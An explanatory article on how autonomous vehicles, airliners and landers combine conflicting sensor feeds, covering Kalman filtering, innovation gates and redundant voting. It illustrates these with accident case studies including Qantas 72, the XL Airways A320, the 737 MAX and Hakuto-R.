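# How autonomous systems weigh conflicting sensor data, and when they distrust their own feeds

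## How a machine combines sources and decides which to doubt

Autonomous vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and weapons act on streams of data called feeds. A feed that arrives over a link from another machine is called telemetry. A self-driving car steers using cameras, often along with radar or lidar (which measures distance by laser). An airliner's flight computers use airspeed and the angle at which the air meets the wing, and a lunar lander calculates its height from accelerometers and an altimeter. All feeds contain errors, so a machine with more than one needs a rule for what to do when they disagree.

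Sensor fusion combines several feeds into one estimate of the state of the world, such as a position or a speed. Much of it is based on a method that Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. NASA used this method to navigate both Apollo spacecraft, according to the agency's handbook, *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025). Any fusion rule can use a wrong reading, which is a false acceptance, or discard a right one, which is a false rejection. Making one of these errors rarer usually makes the other more common.

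Engineers often say that a system "trusts" its GPS or has "lost confidence" in a camera, but these words refer to numbers rather than attitudes. Trust in a source is either the weight its readings get in an average or an estimated probability that they are right, as in the trust scores that some networked vehicles keep for one another. Pei, Biswas and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, define confidence in a measuring device by its variance, the average squared distance of its readings from their mean. Lower variance means higher confidence. A sensor can therefore rate high confidence and still be badly wrong, because its readings can cluster tightly around a wrong value.

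### How readings go wrong

Sensor errors include noise, which is random scatter around the right value, and bias, which is a steady offset. Pei and colleagues illustrate the two with a pair of thermometers in a place where the true temperature is 60 °C. One thermometer's readings centre on 58 °C and the other's on 63 °C. Averaging many readings from each thermometer shrinks the scatter but leaves the errors of two and three degrees. The usual form of Kalman's method assumes that the sensors have no bias, so an engineer has to remove any bias beforehand or have the software estimate it along with everything else.

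A fault is a defect in a sensor, its wiring or its software. *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* (Butler, 2008), a NASA introduction to building computers that survive failures, distinguishes faults that are permanent, faults that pass, and faults that come and go. A device that keeps sending plausible wrong numbers is much harder to detect than one that stops sending data.

Deception differs from a fault in that a person chooses the false value. A broken sensor gives a believable value only by accident, but an attacker who knows the system's checks can choose values that pass them. Jamming drowns out a signal so that a receiver gets nothing, while spoofing supplies a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) sorts attacks by where they enter: the thing observed,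 the sensor, or the report on its way to be combined with others.

### Voting

The oldest defence is to carry several copies of a sensor and compare them. With two copies, a machine can detect that one has failed, but not which one. That is enough for what Butler calls a self-checking pair, in which a comparator shuts both units down when their outputs differ and another pair takes over.

With three copies, the system can keep working after one fails. Computers that process identical inputs should produce identical outputs, so designers can require a bit-for-bit match in a majority vote. Sensor readings never match exactly, so designers commonly take the middle value. If three sensors report 176, 177 and 107 for a quantity whose true value is 177, the middle value is 176, while the average is about 153. Butler explains why this works for any single fault. If the faulty reading is the highest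 or lowest, the middle value comes from a good sensor, and if the faulty reading is in the middle, it lies between two good readings and can't be far off.

Taking the middle value hides a fault without identifying it. If the bad sensor stays in the vote and a second one fails and drops to 110, the vote takes the middle of 107, 110 and 177 and returns 110, which is wrong. So the software also needs a limit on how far a sensor may stray from the middle value before the system drops it. A tight limit produces false alarms, while a loose one misses real failures, and Butler warns that finding the right limit takes extensive testing. Waiting even a few minutes to see whether a fault passes hardly reduces the reliability of a typical voting system.

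Adding a fourth unit helps only if the system removes the first unit that fails. Otherwise, two faults can leave a tie. In Butler's example of a command to release a parachute, two good computers report "true" and two faulty ones report "false", and the voting logic could easily pick the wrong pair.

### When a faulty unit sends different values to different peers

All this assumes that every voter receives the same readings. In many systems, each of three computers reads one sensor and sends the value to the other two, and a fault in that exchange can send different values to different computers. In Butler's example, the true value is again 177. The two good channels send 176 and 177, while the faulty channel sends 207 to the first computer, 7 to the second and 107 to the third. The first computer then has 176, 207 and 177, and selects 177 as the middle value. The other two select 176. All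 three computers have processed their inputs correctly, but under exact-match voting the first looks faulty and the system may shut it out. Under middle-value voting nothing happens at once, but if the fault lasts, the good channels can drift apart until one of them crosses the limit.

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that three processors can't tolerate one faulty one if it can send conflicting or altered values, though engineers had generally assumed they could. Suppose processor C sends the value 1 to A and 2 to B. When A asks B what C sent, B answers 2. A can't tell whether C sent different values or sent 1 to both and a faulty B altered it, because A receives the same messages in either case. A has to record 1 if C is sound, so it must record 1 here as well. By the same reasoning B records 2, and the two good processors disagree.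 More rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty processor can keep up the pattern indefinitely.

A fourth unit breaks the deadlock. In the first round, all four units exchange their values, and in the second, each passes on what it received. Each unit then has three reports of every other unit's value, one direct and two relayed. It accepts the value that at least two reports share, or a fixed default if all three differ. If the unit that sent the value is working correctly, at least two of the three reports are correct. If that unit is the faulty one, the other three relay its values accurately, so they all hold the same set of reports and reach the same result. That result may be wrong, but this does no harm as long as all three use it.

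In general, tolerating f faulty units requires at least 3f + 1 units in all, and the procedure takes f + 1 rounds of messages. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982, reprinted 2019) restates this result as a parable about generals, some of whom are traitors, and engineers call these faults Byzantine after it. The bound applies when faulty units can alter the messages they relay. If each message carries a code that only its originator can produce, a relay can withhold a value but can't change it undetected, and Pease and colleagues show that the good units can then agree however many units are faulty. A majority vote on the outcome still needs more good units than bad, which means at least 2f + 1 units in all.

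The fourth unit can be cheaper than a full processor. Butler describes a Draper Laboratory design that used three full processors and three relay circuits of about 50 logic gates each. The problem also occurs in practice. NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, a collection of such incidents, includes several from the Space Shuttle.

### Weighting by variance

A middle-value vote uses one reading and ignores the size of the others. When sensors differ in quality, an average that favours the precise ones does better. Pei and colleagues derive the best weights for two estimates x₁ and x₂ with variances σ₁² and σ₂², on the condition that the errors of one are uncorrelated with the errors of the other. A weighted average (1 − α)x₁ + αx₂ has the variance

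(1 − α)²σ₁² + α²σ₂²

and the value of α that makes this smallest is σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). In other words, each estimate gets a weight proportional to 1/σ², the inverse of its variance. The optimal α has a name of its own, the Kalman gain K, and with it the result becomes

fused value = x₁ + K(x₂ − x₁)
fused variance = (1 − K)σ₁²

The fused estimate has a smaller variance than either input, so even a poor sensor improves the estimate a little, and only a sensor with no precision should get a weight of zero. These weights are the best ones even if the errors do not follow a bell curve.

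A Kalman filter applies the same formula repeatedly, with a prediction as the first estimate and a new reading as the second. For a vehicle moving along a line at a known speed v, the filter keeps a position estimate x and its variance P, and each cycle has two steps.

Predict: x⁻ = x + v·Δt and P⁻ = P + Q
Update: x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻) and P = (1 − K)P⁻, where K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)

Here x⁻ and P⁻ are the predicted position and its variance, Δt is the time since the last cycle, and z is the new reading. Q allows for whatever the motion model leaves out, such as wind or a bump in the road, and R is the sensor's variance. Uncertainty grows with each prediction and shrinks with each reading. The difference z − x⁻ is called the innovation. Real systems track position, speed, orientation and sensor biases together, using matrices instead of single numbers, but the logic is the same.

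For example, the last estimate put the vehicle at 90 m with a variance of 3. The vehicle moves at 10 m/s, one second has passed and Q is 1, so the prediction is 100 m with a variance of 4, or a standard deviation of 2 m. A sensor with a standard deviation of 1 m now reads 103 m. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, so the fused position is 100 + 0.8 × 3 = 102.4 m. Its variance is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.89 m. As expected, the fused estimate is closer to the sensor reading, the more precise source, and is more precise than either source.

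If the sensor reads 120 m instead, the fused position is 100 + 0.8 × 20 = 116 m, and the standard deviation is still 0.89 m. This position fits neither source, since it lies eight of the prediction's standard deviations from the prediction and four of the sensor's from the reading. Yet anyone looking only at the output would see a position accurate to within a metre. The formula for the variance contains only P⁻ and R, so the stated uncertainty stays the same however much the prediction and the reading disagree.

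### The gate

Designers therefore test each reading before using it to update the estimate. The innovation includes the errors of both the prediction and the reading, so its expected variance in the example is 4 + 1 = 5. Dividing the squared innovation by this variance shows how unusual the reading is. The ratio is 9/5 = 1.8 for 103 m and 400/5 = 80 for 120 m. If the errors are normal and the stated variances are right, the ratio stays below 3.84 in 95% of cases. A gate set at 3.84 accepts the 103 m reading and discards the 120 m reading.

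When a reading consists of several numbers, the ratio becomes νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the vector of innovations and S is its expected covariance matrix. The threshold rises with the number of components. At the 99.9% level, it is 10.83 for a single number and 16.27 for a three-dimensional position. *FusionCore* (Kharwar, 2026) describes an open-source program for robots that uses both thresholds by default.

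No setting removes both kinds of error. The table continues the example and adds a sensor that has developed a 6 m bias, with its noise unchanged.

| Threshold | Readings that pass | Correct readings discarded | Readings with a 6 m bias accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.84 (95%) | 95.6 to 104.4 m | 1 in 20 | 23% |
| 6.63 (99%) | 94.2 to 105.8 m | 1 in 100 | 46% |
| 10.83 (99.9%) | 92.6 to 107.4 m | 1 in 1,000 | 73% |

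At a false rejection rate of one in twenty, a sensor that reports ten times a second, as many do, has a good reading rejected about every two seconds. These rejections do little harm as long as good readings keep arriving in between, but they become a problem when they come in a row.

Accepting a single false reading can make a filter reject correct ones. Suppose a filter without a gate accepted the 120 m reading, and someone then switched the gate on. The next reading is correct but lies 14 m behind the new prediction. The prediction's variance is now 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, the innovation's expected variance is 2.8, and the ratio is 14²/2.8 = 70. The gate rejects the correct reading because the filter assigns a low variance to a wrong position. Each further prediction adds 1 to the variance, so if the offset stays at 14 m, the gate will reject correct readings for about fifty cycles before accepting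 one.

When a filter starts rejecting readings because its own variance is too small, but its position estimate still looks sound, Carpenter and D'Souza suggest resetting the variance and keeping the estimate. They also recommend giving operators a switch for each type of measurement, with settings to apply the gate, always block the data, or always force it in. FusionCore has an automatic override for one input, the position from a camera-based mapping system. After ten rejections in a row, the program stops treating the camera system's positions as errors and realigns that system's map to the filter's current position. This rule suits a mapping system that has lost its place and started a new map, but if it were applied to a satellite receiver, an attacker could take control by keeping up a false signal for long enough.

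### When the stated uncertainty is wrong

The gate doesn't need to know the true position, so it can be used in the field. But *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) notes that the test relies on the filter's own uncertainty figures being right. If the sensor in the example really has a standard deviation of 5 m but the software still assumes 1 m, the 3.84 gate will reject about 42% of its readings, even though the sensor is unbiased and has not degraded.

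One remedy is to let the software revise its noise figures. On average, the ratio should equal the number of components in the reading. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), on locating moving devices by radio, describes a filter that tracks a running average of the ratio and rescales its assumed noise by a factor between 0.5 and 2 when the average drifts from that value. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that the standard comparison with that value isn't valid for accepted readings alone, because the gate has already removed those with large ratios. For readings with one component and a 95% gate, the ratio would average about 0.76 among accepted readings in a perfectly tuned filter, instead of 1, and an engineer who forgot the gate would conclude that the noise figures were too high.

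Kharwar's trials show both kinds of error on a real machine. Kharwar compared FusionCore with robot_localization, an older and widely used program, on recordings of twelve drives by a Segway robot around a University of Michigan campus, each 55 to 92 minutes long. The robot had wheel sensors, gyroscopes, accelerometers and ordinary GPS, and a more precise satellite system recorded its true path. The GPS data came with a stated standard deviation of 3 m, but the median error ranged from 2.6 to 5.7 m depending on the day. One fix in twenty was off by more than 9.7 m on the best day and more than 53 m on the worst.

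The older program kept the 3 m figure throughout. Its gate rejected fixes that were rough but usable, so it fell back on counting wheel turns, a method whose errors accumulate with distance. On one drive its root-mean-square error reached 268.9 m. FusionCore, which re-estimates the GPS noise from the last 50 innovations, had an error of 12.1 m on the same drive, and it had the lower error on ten of the twelve drives. Kharwar, who wrote FusionCore, attributes the gap mainly to the wrong 3 m figure. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPS errors were almost the same on 11 May and 28 September 2012, yet the older program was off by 11.5 m in May and 55.7 m in September.

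On 20 August the result was reversed, with an error of 98.3 m for FusionCore and 10.6 m for the older program. After 211 seconds without GPS, the robot received 105 fixes within 24 seconds, all marked as good but between 720 and 840 m from its true position. Kharwar suggests that the cause was spoofing or signals reflected from buildings, but there isn't enough data to tell which. FusionCore loosens its gate after a long gap because the position really is uncertain by then, so it accepted every false fix. Its position error jumped to about 788 m and took some three minutes to clear. The older program kept the false fixes out because its gate was tighter, though that gate was too tight on most of the other drives.

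Kharwar proposes checking physical plausibility before the gate by rejecting any fix that implies a speed above, for example, 20 m/s. The idea is sound, but that limit would have let the false fixes through. *FusionCore* gives the implied speed as about 3,400 m/s, but 720 m over a gap of 211 seconds is 3.4 m/s. A limit close to the robot's own speed of about 1.5 m/s should have caught them.

Delay alone can also cause an otherwise accurate measurement to be rejected. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs*, from the journal of the Institute of Navigation, warns of this problem and notes that camera systems are especially prone to it because image processing takes time. In the running example, a perfect reading that arrives half a second late describes a point 5 m behind the vehicle. Its ratio is 25/5 = 5, so the 3.84 gate discards it.

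A gate that checks one reading at a time lets small persistent errors through. An innovation of 2 m gives a ratio of only 0.8 and raises no alarm. But chance alone would hardly ever produce 25 independent innovations that average 2 m, because their average has an expected variance of 5/25 = 0.2, which gives a ratio of 4/0.2 = 20. Haydon and Brashar, of Sandia National Laboratories, call tests of single readings snapshot monitors and tests of a series of readings sequence monitors, and describe these as the main kinds in use. Even a sequence monitor can miss a bias, because the prediction comes partly from the same sensor's earlier readings, and a lone biased sensor soon pulls the prediction along with it. In the example, the first reading with a 2 m bias moves the estimate by 1.6 m, and within a few cycles the innovations are back near zero while the position stays 2 m out. An attacker who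 shifts a false signal slowly enough exploits the same effect. Detecting such an error requires a second source that doesn't share it.

### Sensors that fail together

Both voting and weighted averaging assume that sensor errors are independent. A common-cause failure breaks this assumption by making several sensors wrong at once. Butler's list of causes includes software bugs, manufacturing defects, lightning, vibration at launch and a shared power supply. If three sensors share the same error, a middle-value vote among them will return that error with no sign of disagreement.

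Errors that are only partly shared between sensors also cause problems. If n sensors each have variance σ² and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With σ = 1 m and no correlation, averaging three sensors reduces the standard deviation to 0.58 m. With ρ = 0.5, it falls only to 0.82 m, and adding more sensors can't bring it below 0.71 m. A filter that assumes independence will still calculate 0.58 m for three sensors, so its gate will be correspondingly too narrow.

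Identical backup units give weak protection because one event can disable them all. In September 2005 a solar flare upset the electronics of the Rosetta space probe, leaving its main star tracker, a camera that finds the craft's orientation from the stars, in start-up mode and the second one in standby. Designers respond by making the backup different. The Space Shuttle had four main computers and a fifth with separately written software, and Butler reports that by 2008 no crew had needed the fifth. But in experiments, programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict, so Butler prefers backups that do the job by a different method altogether. Extra units also need logic to choose between them, and that logic can fail. In flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter, most of the problems that engineers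 discovered came from defects in the software that managed the redundancy.

An independent channel is a source that works on a different principle or by a different path, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason. On ice, wheel sensors count turns even when the wheels spin without moving the vehicle, and a second wheel sensor will often give the same false reading. FusionCore can instead use speed from radar or satellite signals, which measure motion without touching the ground. A difference between that speed and the wheel speed reveals the slip.

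Software can also check a sensor without adding another. Acceleration, speed and position depend on one another, so software can use the remaining sensors to calculate what a missing or doubtful one should read. Butler calls this analytic redundancy. A related method runs a mathematical model of a component on the same inputs as the component and reports a failure when their outputs diverge. Such checks are limited by the accuracy of the model, which has to describe the particular vehicle and its current condition.

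NASA's handbook applies the idea to the whole filter by recommending that spacecraft keep a backup ephemeris, a second record of the orbit that the software carries forward using the laws of motion, without measurements. Bad readings can't corrupt this record, so a growing gap between it and the filter's estimate warns that one of them is wrong, and the backup can replace the filter if it fails. The backup loses accuracy over time as the effects of small forces such as atmospheric drag add up. On long missions, the software therefore has to refresh it from the filter at intervals, and each refresh copies whatever error the filter has at that moment.

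## Airliners: three sensors and a vote

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the air meets it at too steep an angle. The flight computers of modern Airbus airliners monitor this angle of attack and automatically push the nose down if it gets too high. A falsely high reading can therefore make the aircraft dive, and a falsely low one can let it stall. To guard against both, each aircraft carries three sensors, and the computers compare their readings. This comparison failed on a Qantas flight in October 2008, when it accepted bad data from one unit, and on an XL Airways flight that November, when it rejected the only good sensor.

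### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 ft in smooth air when it abruptly pitched nose-down. It did so again, less violently, almost three minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset* (2011), traced both movements to bad data from one of the aircraft's three air data units and to a gap in the rule the flight computers used to compare the three units' data.

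Each unit calculates airspeed, altitude and angle of attack from its own probes on the fuselage, and pitch and position from motion sensors inside its case. The angle-of-attack probe is a small vane that lines up with the passing air. In cruise, the angle of attack is normally 2 to 3°. All three units send their values to each of the three primary flight control computers.

For most quantities these computers took the middle of the three values. Angle of attack needed a different rule because vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 sit close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand vanes can be wrong by a similar amount and outvote the left-hand vane, even if it is the most accurate. Airbus had at first used the rule from its smaller A320. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares most of the A330's systems, vanes 2 and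 3 gave wrong values for a time and the computers rejected the correct value from unit 1.

Airbus then wrote the rule that the A330 still used in 2008. The computers checked the values 25 times a second, as follows:

- They normally used the average of units 1 and 2, one from each side of the aircraft, and limited how fast that average could change.
- If unit 1 or unit 2 strayed too far from the middle of the three values, they ignored the current readings and kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
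- If any unit stayed too far from the middle value for more than one second, they rejected it for the rest of the flight. Unit 3 then stood in for unit 1 or 2 if necessary.

The hold kept a brief spike out of the calculation, and a lasting failure led to rejection before the hold ended. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could use an old value while manoeuvring, so the computers had to take in a current value when the hold ended. They therefore accepted the first average after a hold without comparing it with unit 3 or limiting how much it could change, and no new hold could begin until they had accepted it.

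Two spikes could get past this rule if the first ended within a second and the second was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with these values:

| Time after the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value used by the computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° (average) |
| 0 s | spike | about 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
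| Within 1 s | normal again | about 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | about 2.3° | 26° (average, unchecked) |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | about 2.3° | 26° |
| After 1.6 s | normal again | about 2.3° | falling gradually to the true value |

Unit 3 worked normally throughout the flight, so a plain middle-value vote at 1.2 seconds would have returned about 2.3°.

The false 26° set off two automatic responses. The stall protection moved the elevators by 4°, and a separate function that counters the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6°. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect. The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 ft in 23 seconds. At least 60 passengers were sitting with their seat belts undone, and the movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers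 and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people had serious injuries, and another 39 received hospital treatment.

The spikes came from unit 1's processor, which probably attached the value of one quantity to the label of another and sent the result marked as valid. The ATSB could not determine what triggered the fault. It judged software errors, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference unlikely, and lacked the evidence to say whether a high-energy particle had struck a chip. The fault appeared only three times in over 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit. When that unit first had the fault, in September 2006, it caused false stall warnings for half an hour, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. Even on 7 October 2008, the computers filtered out almost all the spikes.

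By the end of 2009, A330s and A340s had flown over 28 million hours with only this one false pitch-down, a rate of about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The European guidance allowed up to 10 per 100 million hours for a failure this severe, and Airbus had set itself a target of less than 0.1. But with only one event, the rate is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 20 per 100 million hours.

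In their safety assessment, Airbus's engineers had foreseen a false pitch-down that the pilots could not counteract. The only cause they found was two units going wrong together, which they calculated would happen less than once in a billion hours. They had also considered spikes from a single unit, but in their experience very few occurred on any one flight, and they concluded that the rule could cope. In effect, the rule was designed for faults that either pass or persist. A fault that keeps coming and going never lasts the full second needed for rejection, and it can get through each time a hold ends.

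Having several computers didn't help, because they all followed the same rule. Each computer had two channels that checked each other. Different teams had written their software, but from the same specification, so both channels accepted the spike. But the channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, and the mismatch made one computer after another lose some of its functions. By the end of the second pitch-down the system had reverted to "alternate law", a mode without the stall protection, so a third pitch-down as strong as the first was unlikely. The ATSB also found it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed an aircraft. Below 500 ft the stall protection waits two seconds before acting, and the computers would reject the unit before a spike lasted that long. The function that added the other 6° doesn't operate on approach.

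Airbus first told crews to switch off a unit that showed the symptoms. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008, the crew switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds. The redesigned software still averages units 1 and 2, but it drops the 1.2-second hold and rejects any unit whose values oscillate. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

The ATSB mentions other checks that could have stopped the spike, including a comparison between angle of attack and pitch. In still air with the wings level, the pitch angle is roughly the angle of climb plus the angle of attack, so an aircraft in level flight with its nose 2° up can't have an angle of attack of 50°. Motion sensors measure pitch and a vane measures angle of attack, so the two readings are independent. The ATSB acknowledges that every extra check adds complexity and its own chance of error.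 The 1.2-second hold, which was added to fix an earlier problem, is an example.

### Two frozen sensors outvote a third

Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France for a check of its systems before XL Airways Germany was due to return it to its owner, Air New Zealand. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, outlines the flight in *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. In level flight at 32,000 ft, angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving and stayed stuck until the flight ended. *Case study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016), drawing on the BEA's findings, reports that they had stuck at almost identical positions. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors. Water got into at least two of them and froze during the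 flight.

Later, at relatively low altitude, the crew tested the stall protection by slowing down until the computers should have intervened. As the aircraft slowed, its true angle of attack rose, but sensors 1 and 2 still gave the values from cruise. Sensor 3 could still move, but the computers rejected its readings because they disagreed with the other two, so the protection never acted. The crew did not know about the ice, and most airliners don't display angle of attack to their pilots. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people aboard.

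The vote relied on sensors failing separately. But two vanes that freeze in steady flight both stay at the value that was correct when they froze, so they continue to agree. The fault triggers no alarm until the true angle changes, when the working sensor disagrees with the other two and looks like the faulty one.

The rule that Airbus wrote for the A330 after the 1991 test flight would not have saved this aircraft, because it averages sensors 1 and 2, which were frozen, and rejects sensor 3 if it differs from them for more than a second. Airbus knew of this weakness, but the A330's safety assessment put the scenario at less than once in a billion hours, based on failure analyses from the makers of the air data units. The rate at which units fail can't be used to estimate how often someone will hose down two unprotected vanes together.

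The same fault can also cause a dive. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people aboard was climbing out of Bilbao when sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5°, according to an Airbus analysis in AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014*. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, give a constant 4.2° for sensor 1. The protection activates at a smaller angle as an aircraft flies faster, and at Mach 0.675 that angle had fallen to 4.2°. The computers therefore treated an ordinary climb as an approaching stall. The first officer pulled the sidestick back to 75% of its travel, but the nose still dropped from 4.5° above the horizon to 3.5° below it, and the aircraft lost 4,000 ft.

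The pilots stopped the descent by holding the sidestick back, and had to keep holding it to stay level. They could not restore the correct reading, because the computers had already rejected the unit with the working sensor. Later, after consulting the airline's maintenance staff, they switched off one of the two units with a frozen sensor. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that this left the flight control system with too few units for its stall protection, so the protection shut down. The pilots no longer had to hold the stick back and could engage the autopilot again.

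A fourth vane of the same type might not have helped. *How safe is (airbus) fly by wire?* (737Jock, 2012), a post on a pilots' forum, reproduces a European emergency directive about an A330 on which all three sensors jammed during a climb. The suspected cause was the plates fitted around the sensors. Since then, an airworthiness directive from the US Department of Transportation has required new software across the A320 family to detect blocked sensors, including several at once, and a later directive ordered a further upgrade after more reports of multiple blockages. Because a working vane is hardly ever still, such software can treat a reading that stays constant while speed and pitch change as suspect, even if all the other sensors agree with it.

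### One sensor out of two on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side (Fear of Landing, *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*), but its automatic nose-down function, MCAS, acted on only one of them. In October 2018 a faulty reading from that sensor made MCAS push Lion Air Flight 610 into a steep dive off Java, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesian investigators listed the dependence on one sensor among nine contributing factors (AIN, *Lion Air crash report cites failures Boeing FAA and crew*, 2019). The left sensor also gave wrong values on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

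A large difference between the two sensors' readings would have been reason enough to switch MCAS off, and the aircraft would have lost little without it. According to The Independent, Boeing described the purpose of MCAS as making the MAX feel and fly like other 737s, and *Case study Lion Air 610* (Albright, 2019) says the aircraft needed this help only in rare conditions. An occasional needless shutdown would have been far less dangerous than a dive triggered by false data.

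Boeing's design relied on the pilots to catch a bad sensor. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, it followed US guidance that they would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and MCAS activated repeatedly. The Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were wrong once the activations repeated. On the Qantas A330, the false command had a fixed limit and the stall protection stopped operating after the second pitch-down, so the crew had time to recover.

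### Handing the aircraft to the crew

If the computers can't tell which source is right, they can stop using all of them and leave the flying to the pilots. Air France Flight 447, another A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed readings became inconsistent. Ice crystals probably caused this by getting into the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. The BEA described the inconsistency as temporary, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The flight control system, working as designed, rejected the air data, disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust, and reverted to a mode with fewer protections, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

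The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. Neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and neither had training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, their control inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe flight limits. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but they did not recover from the stall. The aircraft fell from 35,000 ft to the ocean in about four and a half minutes, and all 228 people aboard died.

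The computers correctly identified the speeds as unreliable. What they should have done next is disputed, but the other accidents are a good argument for handing control to the crew. An automatic protection that acts on a false value can overpower a pilot who can see that something is wrong, as happened to the Qantas captain and the Lufthansa first officer. A crew can also use information from outside the vote. The Qantas captain saw that the speed and altitude on his own display were fluctuating while the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady. He flew by those for the rest of the flight and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. He had also disconnected the second autopilot himself, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required.

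That handover was easier than the one over the Atlantic because the Qantas crew had two good air data units, working standby instruments, daylight and clear weather, and the captain was already at the controls. On Flight 447, a single cause had disrupted the airspeed readings together, so the pilots could not rely on comparing displays to find a good one. They also had to take over in the conditions that had caused the failure, and the aircraft no longer had its full protection against a stall.

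A crew may also miss a fault that the software has detected. The ATSB investigated another flight on which blocked drain holes in the pitot probes caused wrong airspeeds in all three systems at various times during take-off and climb. The computers detected the problem and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust. The pilots did not notice the wrong speeds, partly because other messages had displaced the on-screen alert that would have prompted them to compare the readings. They landed safely. The Qantas crew also received many warnings, none of which included an instruction to switch off the air data from unit 1. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect them to work that out in the two minutes before the first pitch-down.

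Handing control to the pilots is therefore easiest to defend when they have a working source that the computers are not using, and enough time and practice to use it. With every pitot tube blocked, the best such source is pitch and engine thrust. For a given weight and altitude, a known pitch attitude and thrust setting produce a predictable speed, and neither measurement comes from a pitot tube. Both are also available to software. In principle, an autopilot could hold the last steady pitch and thrust while the crew worked out what had failed, and this might have carried Flight 447 through at least part of its temporary loss of airspeed data. But turbulence or a change in the engines can make the held settings wrong. The software would also need a rule for when to trust the airspeed again, and the A330's angle-of-attack logic failed at that step over the Indian Ocean.

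## Lunar landers: a true altitude ignored and a false one believed

A robotic lander has no pilot to take over when its instruments disagree, and it can't climb away and try again. Its software usually has two sources for height, an inertial measurement unit and an altimeter. The inertial unit senses acceleration and rotation, which the software adds up over time to get speed, orientation and position. Small errors add up too, so the estimate drifts. The altimeter measures the distance to the ground with a laser or radar. It doesn't drift, but it can break or fail to pick up an echo. On ispace's Hakuto-R Mission 1 and on Schiaparelli, a Mars lander of the European Space Agency (ESA), the altimeter was right and the software's own estimate was wrong. In both cases the engineers had planned only for a bad altimeter.

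### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Tokyo company ispace, which sells transport to the Moon, attempted its first landing on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander began its descent at 00:40 from a height of about 100 km and was due to touch down at 01:43. SpaceNews, reporting on the company's briefing, says the height from the inertial unit at first agreed with the laser rangefinder's readings.

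Then the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, its target, and the ground below it dropped by about 3 km. The rangefinder's reading correctly rose by the same amount. The gap between this reading and the software's own estimate was too large, so the software treated the rangefinder as faulty and ignored its data from then on. The lander went on braking as planned. When its estimated height reached zero, it was upright and sinking at less than 1 m/s, but it was still about 5 km up. It kept sinking slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 m/s.

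The drop at the rim accounts for only about 3 km of that 5 km error, and ispace didn't explain the rest in its announcement. Drift is a likely cause, since nothing corrected the inertial estimate after the lander crossed the rim, but the ground may also have kept dropping.

ispace had included the filter on purpose. Ryo Ujiie, its chief technology officer, said that it was there to protect the control system against a failed sensor. That is a reasonable aim. A rangefinder that wrongly reads high can bring a lander down too fast, and one that wrongly reads low can make it brake too early and waste its fuel.

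The software wrongly predicted what the rangefinder would read. The reading depends on the lander's position and the height of the ground beneath it, while an inertial unit measures only the lander's own motion. This hardly matters over a plain, but over a crater rim, even a perfect inertial estimate and a perfect rangefinder will disagree by the height of the cliff unless the software also has a map of the terrain. With such a map, it could have predicted the jump.

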